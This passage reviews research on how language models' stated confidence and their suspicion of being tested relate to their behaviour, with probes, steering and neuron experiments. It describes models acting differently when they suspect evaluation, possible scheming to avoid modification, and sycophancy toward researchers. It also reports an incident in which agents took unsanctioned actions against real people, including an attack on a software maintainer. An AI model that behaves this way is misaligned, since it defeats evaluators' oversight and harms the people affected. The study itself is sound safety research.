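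Such a gap could arise mechanically. If a model abstained on every answer it rated below "Likely", its ratings would predict abstention perfectly, even if they predicted correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that calibrated confidence could explain. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median score 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that the ratings reflect the model's readiness to commit to an answer more than the evidence for that answer.

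Another explanation is that the model's estimate of its own accuracy is often wrong. If the model overestimates how likely an answer is to be right, it will rate that answer highly and commit to it, although the answer is no more likely to be right. These errors would leave a remainder that predicts the decision but not correctness, even if the ratings matched the estimate. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence, but this test can't distinguish errors in the estimate from a separate readiness to commit.

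In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the token just after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt offering abstention, predicted whether the model would later abstain with a score of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for correctness. Along the probe's direction, the answers fell into two well-separated groups. The smaller group contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the abstention rate of 15.3%. This looks more like a decision that had already formed than a gradual scale of confidence. But a classifier with thousands of activations can separate 2,000 cases too neatly when tested on its own training cases, so the 0.94, which comes from held-out cases, is safer evidence than the separation into two groups.

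Kumaran then built one direction from answers with high and low verbal ratings and another from answers with high and low calibrated confidence, and removed the part of the first that it shared with the second. The activations came from before the model could abstain, so the resulting direction avoids the main problem with the one in the earlier study. Steering against it made Gemma 4 abstain more, but steering along it made the model abstain only slightly less, perhaps because it already rarely abstained.

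The steering result is the best evidence in either study that something related to the ratings can change the decision, though it comes from only one model because the two directions in Gemma 3 were too similar to separate. Kumaran claims that the written rating and the decision reflect a shared internal state, not that the rating causes the decision. If that state is the model's estimate of being right, the rating measures confidence, but if it is a decision already made, the rating is a mislabeled by-product.

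A link between confidence and abstention under one prompt may not hold under another. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was so large that frequent abstention was the best policy. Their stated confidence didn't respond to the penalty either, which is reasonable, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Kumaran's main prompts, by contrast, included a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry, and the abstention rates depended heavily on such wording. GPT-4o abstained on 72% of one set of questions with the warning and on 35% without it.

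### Testing stated beliefs against choices

Researchers can also test, without access to a model's activations, whether its stated probabilities fit its choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients. They asked for the probability that each patient had a certain condition and, in a separate context, asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, which is a form of abstention. They tested whether the choices could have come from a roughly rational agent that believed the stated probabilities, without assuming anything about how that agent valued the possible outcomes.

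Their first test is whether the stated probability contains all the information the model uses to judge if the patient is ill. Suppose a model states a probability of 30% for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses 50 of them and rules the condition out for the other 50. If 40% of the patients it diagnosed are ill but only 20% of the others are, the model's choices reflect information that its stated probability left out. The second test is whether, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift consistently towards those that are more valuable if the patient is ill.

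Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on four medical tasks with DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5. All 16 combinations of task and model failed the first test, though often not by much. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15% for Llama and 5–6% for the others. The reduction was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations. On the second test, choices clearly shifted as they should in nine combinations and clearly violated the test's condition in one, Llama on the fever task. The other six were inconclusive.

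A model can fail the first test without hiding anything. If it rounds both 68% and 72% to 70% but diagnoses only the patient at 72%, its choice contains information that the rounded number lost. The reason for the failure makes little difference to a mediation analysis. If a researcher used the stated probability as the mediator between a symptom and a diagnosis, the regression would count the influence of the missing information as a direct effect of the symptom.

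Passing both tests would not show that the stated probability, or a belief behind it, caused the choice. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both exactly when its statements and choices are indistinguishable from those of some agent that holds the stated belief and belongs to the class they define as roughly rational. They compare a pass to failing to disprove a report, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

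## Stated suspicion of being tested and its effect on behaviour

Yamin and colleagues asked models what they believed about each patient. While reasoning about a task, models may also write, without being asked, that it looks like a test. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested, rather than in ordinary use, evaluation awareness.

Evaluators want to know whether a model behaves well because it believes it is being tested. A model that refuses a harmful request only because it suspects a test may comply when a real user makes the same request. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, cited rising evaluation awareness as one reason to interpret its April 2026 sabotage results cautiously.

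Models' suspicion that they are being tested is also becoming common. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The share was much higher in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of an AI system, such as tests of whether a model resists being shut down. Evaluators therefore have fewer runs without this suspicion in those scenarios, where they need such runs most.

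A mediation analysis would use the scenario's realism as the treatment, the model's stated suspicion of being tested as the mediator, and its behaviour as the outcome. But realism is a vague treatment. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that in scenarios designed to tempt agents into harmful acts, awareness of being evaluated depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was.

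### Runs with and without the remark

Models tend to behave more safely when they mention being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues write in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) that this correlation often holds across models, citing Santiago Aranguri and Joseph Bloom's *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (May 2026).

The raw difference in refusal rates between runs that mention a test and runs that don't can be large. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) gave each of 440 harmful requests to the reasoning model QwQ-32B three times. Its chain of thought mentioned a test in 108 of the 1,320 runs. The model refused in about 95% of those runs and about 57% of the others.

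But the same features of a request can produce both the remark and the refusal. One task in the study asked the model to post hateful comments urging people to protest at a refugee centre. That request is crude enough to look like a test, but a model could refuse it because it is harmful, even without suspecting a test.

Suppose a model receives 100 crude requests and 100 subtle ones. It mentions a test in 50 of the crude cases and 10 of the subtle ones. It refuses 90% of the crude requests and 30% of the subtle ones, whether or not it has mentioned a test. It therefore refuses 48 of the 60 requests where it mentions a test (80%) and 72 of the 140 where it doesn't (51%). The refusal rates differ by 29 percentage points, although mentioning a test had no effect on any decision.

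Comparing reruns of a single prompt would remove this problem but not the influence of earlier reasoning. In the refugee case, QwQ-32B wrote that the set-up might be a test of whether it followed ethical guidelines, and then concluded that it should refuse. A model already likely to refuse may write such a remark to justify refusing.

The remarks also differ in content. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks that the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often after remarks about ability. *Why did my model do that* also distinguishes inferring a test for something in particular from merely noticing that a setting feels artificial. A mediator that records only whether the model mentioned a test combines all of these.

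### Adding and removing the remark

Experiments that edit a model's stated suspicion of being tested have given mixed results. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that injecting it reduced such behaviour. In 2026, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted or removed statements of this suspicion in the chains of thought of eight open models and found much smaller effects. Jonnalagadda (2026), in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, summarises their results as near-zero effects from insertions and small effects from removals.

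The models and tasks differed, so both findings may be right. Inserting a remark may also understate the effect of one that the model writes itself, since models in Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenario often ignored inserted sentences.

Jonnalagadda tested mediation more directly by adding a note to the system prompt that this was an evaluation, that safety researchers would review the answers, and that the answers would be compared with behaviour in deployment. On some prompts, Qwen3-235B mentioned a test only when the note was present. If mentioning a test mediated the note's effect on refusals, refusals should have risen more on those prompts than on prompts where the note produced no such mention.

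In the first sample, they rose by 22.2 points more (interval 1.4 to 42.9). Jonnalagadda then preregistered the analysis and repeated it on new prompts, where the difference was −1.7 points (interval −17.5 to 13.9). A moderate effect is still possible, but the original finding now looks like chance. Even a positive result would have been hard to interpret, because nobody had randomised which prompts produced a remark.

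The note changed how often some models refused, even on prompts where they didn't mention a test. On such prompts, Qwen3-235B refused 21.7 points more often with the note, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused 33.9 points less often. On a different set of prompts, these shifts shrank to 5.4 and 6.7 points, and four other models showed no clear change. It isn't certain that an unspoken belief about being tested caused the shifts, because a model could respond to the words "safety researchers" without drawing any conclusion about its situation.

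### Neurons that affect both the remark and refusal

Feng and colleagues changed the model's activations instead of its text. They identified the neurons whose values differed most between sentences about being tested and the other sentences in the same chains of thought, then held each neuron at its average value for those other sentences. Holding 5,000 neurons fixed reduced the share of runs with remarks about being tested from 12.6–51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%.

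Refusals also fell, possibly because the model no longer had its remark about being tested to read when it wrote its answer, because it suspected a test less even when it didn't mention one, or because the neurons contribute to refusal directly. To measure the direct contribution, the researchers repeated the intervention but preserved the model's activity along a direction associated with refusal.

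Let A be the refusal rate without any intervention, B the rate with the full intervention, and C the rate with the refusal direction preserved. Then:

B − A = (C − A, from runs with a remark) + (C − A, from runs without one) + (B − C)

The first two terms count only the runs named but divide by the total number of runs. For QwQ-32B, the shares were:

| Neurons held fixed | Fall in refusals | Runs that had a remark | Runs that had none | Refusal direction |
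|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the text of the remark explains only 4–10% of the fall. They call this an upper bound because the intervention also changes other things in runs that had a remark.

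The percentages are small partly because remarks were rare. With 10,000 neurons, 4% of the fall is about 0.2 points across all runs. Only 8% of runs had a remark, so refusals fell by roughly 3 points in that group, compared with roughly 2 points in the rest. The conclusion still holds, since losing the remark seems to have added little to the other changes. But on a benchmark where models mention tests in half of all runs, an equally weak effect per remark could account for a much larger share of the fall.

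The strongest evidence comes from a simpler comparison, limited to questions where the model mentioned no test with or without the intervention. On these questions, holding 30,000 neurons fixed reduced refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while doing the same to randomly chosen neurons reduced them only to 54.5%. There was no remark about being tested to remove in these runs, so the intervention must have reduced refusals in some other way.

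It's less clear that unspoken suspicion was involved. The 39–47% attributed to runs without a remark includes everything else these neurons do, and at least one of them promotes words such as "refuse" and "avoid". Holding the chosen neurons fixed lowered the score of a probe for evaluation awareness by 1.98 units before the model had written anything, but holding random neurons fixed also lowered it by 1.07 units. The chosen neurons may partly represent a general caution that makes the model more likely both to refuse and to remark on tests.

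In another experiment, the researchers kept each chain of thought up to the end of its first remark about a test and applied the intervention only to what followed. The refusal rate then fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. This could mean that the remark kept the model refusing, or that the model was already going to refuse. Because refusal rates were about 95%, we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

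### Representation, remarks and steering

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, August 2026) measured models' internal signal of being tested separately from their stated suspicion. The study built probes for six open models from 16 pairs of prompts, one of which contrasted "You are talking to a real user" with "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In every model, the best probe ranked a benchmark prompt as more test-like than a prompt from a real conversation over 70% of the time.

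The models rarely put this distinction into words. Another model, GPT-5.4, scored their responses to 1,000 benchmark prompts from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). Between 93.9% and 99.8% of each model's responses scored 0. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's output and this score was below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions.

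However, the correlation could hardly have been high. If 5% of responses score above zero, the rank correlation is only about 0.38 even when those responses have the most test-like activations. All 1,000 prompts also came from one benchmark, so the models may have recognised most of them as tests to a similar degree. This probe can't predict which responses will contain a remark, but the underlying link could be stronger than the correlation of 0.19 suggests.

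Heidari and colleagues also steered four of the models. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the average score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B, the effects were irregular and many responses were empty. Heidari and colleagues conclude that representation, verbalisation and causal influence are related but not equivalent.

The causal influence here is on what the model says about being tested, since the score doesn't measure whether it behaves more safely. Even that influence could be causal bypassing. At full strength, the added vector was as long as the average activation, and an "evaluation" vector that large may simply make a model write about evaluations without making it suspect a test, as a bread vector makes it write about bread.

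### Suspicion that the model doesn't mention

When models say less often that they suspect a test, they don't necessarily suspect it less. Donnelly and colleagues cite an AISI comparison of two Claude models. When AISI asked the models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, the detection rate was 12.5% for Opus 4.5 and 45.5% for Opus 4.6, but spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A researcher who counted only these remarks would conclude that awareness had declined. But the question itself could have prompted the recognition, so the 45.5% doesn't measure how often Opus 4.6 suspected a test while it was working.

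To study unstated suspicion under controlled conditions, researchers have trained models to show it in their behaviour. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in evaluations than in deployment. They resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detected mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in evaluations, and a smaller one used them 65.3 points more often.

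*Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, a post about similar models, found that by default they stated nearly all their awareness of being tested. Substantial unstated awareness appeared when they had to answer immediately, without reasoning. So the behaviour can persist when the suspicion goes unstated, even in models that would normally state it.

Donnelly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to stop mentioning tests or the sign in its reasoning. In most experiments, a system prompt also told the model that it belonged to this family.

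The trained model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on a standard exam benchmark, but identified the question as a test question in its reasoning only 17% of the time. Telling the model it wasn't being evaluated cut the rate of the sign to 0.1%. On a set of harmful requests, stating in the system prompt that this was an evaluation raised the rate from 2.6% to 93.9%.

The sign was more common on prompts that the original model had described as test questions (rank correlation 0.42), but slightly less common on prompts where that model had remarked that the request seemed intended to evaluate it (−0.09). Safety evaluators care more about the second kind of remark, which the original model made mostly on safety benchmarks.

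The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They used ten linear probes, 22 readouts that translate activations into words, and a model trained to answer questions about activations. None was reliable. The best version of each had a median score across four benchmarks of 0.66 for the probes, 0.72 for the readouts and 0.63 for the trained model, where 0.5 is chance. On one benchmark, whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign with a score of 0.97, so good results there may have had nothing to do with suspicion.

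The researchers built these tools on the original model, and training may have changed how the new model represents a test. The sign is also a report, although an unusual one, and it could partly be a response to multiple-choice formatting. But the experiment shows that a model can distinguish tests from other prompts and act on the distinction without mentioning it in its reasoning.

A model that doesn't mention suspecting a test may therefore still suspect one, and assuming otherwise can badly distort a mediation analysis. Suppose a model suspects a test in 60% of unrealistic scenarios and 20% of realistic ones. It refuses 90% of the time when it suspects a test and 40% of the time when it doesn't, so it refuses 70% of requests in unrealistic scenarios and 50% in realistic ones. Suspicion accounts for the entire 20-point difference.

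Now suppose the model voices only a quarter of its suspicions, so it mentions a test in 15% of unrealistic scenarios and 5% of realistic ones. In the unrealistic scenarios where it doesn't mention a test, it still suspects one more than half the time, and it refuses 66.5% of the time. If it mentioned a test in only 5% of unrealistic scenarios, as in realistic ones, the analysis would predict a refusal rate of 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.665 = 67.6%. The estimated indirect effect is therefore 70 − 67.6 = 2.4 points, which attributes only 12% of the total effect to suspicion, although suspicion accounts for all of it.

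This error is in the opposite direction to the confounding in the earlier example. Comparing runs with and without a remark can overestimate the effect of the words and, in the same data, underestimate the effect of the unspoken belief. It would be equally wrong to assume that every model that makes no remark suspects a test.

### What a suspicious model does

Suspicion of being tested doesn't always make a model's behaviour safer. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 paper by Abdelnabi and Salem, notes that a model which detects a test may comply more readily with harmful requests if it sees no real-world consequences.

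An incident raised this possibility in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. According to the technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, there were 19 such instances in 122 attempts, and it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real.

In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, which covers the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project. The model created an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and tried to win over the project's maintainer. If it thought the maintainer was part of a simulation, its suspicion of being tested may have made the attack more likely. An experimenter could rerun the task and tell the model that the maintainer is real, but the model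 might think this statement is part of the test.

Researchers also disagree about why suspicion would change behaviour. When a model behaves better under observation, many researchers suspect scheming, meaning that the model hides its aims to avoid being modified. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, argue that the model may instead be giving AI researchers what they seem to expect, including striking misbehaviour.

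Baek and colleagues first argue that models told they were deployed still classified 15–55% of interactions as evaluations. A scheming model should behave well when it suspects a test, yet models given such instructions misbehave. But the misbehaviour could come from the other 45–85% of interactions, in which the models reported no evaluation. Baek and colleagues measured suspicion and misbehaviour in separate datasets, so they can't tell whether the two occurred together.

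They also compared activations in GPT-OSS-20B as it processed responses written for monitored and unmonitored users. Features related to ratings averaged 0.07 with monitoring and 0.04 without it, while features related to getting caught averaged 0.15 and 0.14. They read the larger difference in the ratings features as a sign of sycophancy, but the standard errors for those features were 0.03 and 0.02, so the difference may be noise. One passage that activated the ratings features was about a low rating leading to changes in future versions of the model, a concern that would fit a scheming model. Steering with either set of features made the model about equally sensitive to signs of evaluation.

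The best support for this account came from fine-tuning. After training on sycophantic answers, three of four models became clearly better at distinguishing prompts written like a researcher's from those written like an ordinary user's. This suggests that training a model to please people can make it more sensitive to who is asking, but not that sycophancy causes the misbehaviour. Baek and colleagues say their results don't rule out scheming.

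Suspicion of being tested could affect behaviour whether the model is being sycophantic or hiding its aims, so evidence that suspicion mediates the effect of an unrealistic scenario wouldn't show which explanation is right. An experimenter could keep the signs of a test constant and vary what the researchers appear to hope for. If the model misbehaves more when they appear to want an example of misbehaviour, sycophancy is the better explanation. A model hiding its aims should behave well in both conditions, if it believes that misbehaving would lead to it being modified.
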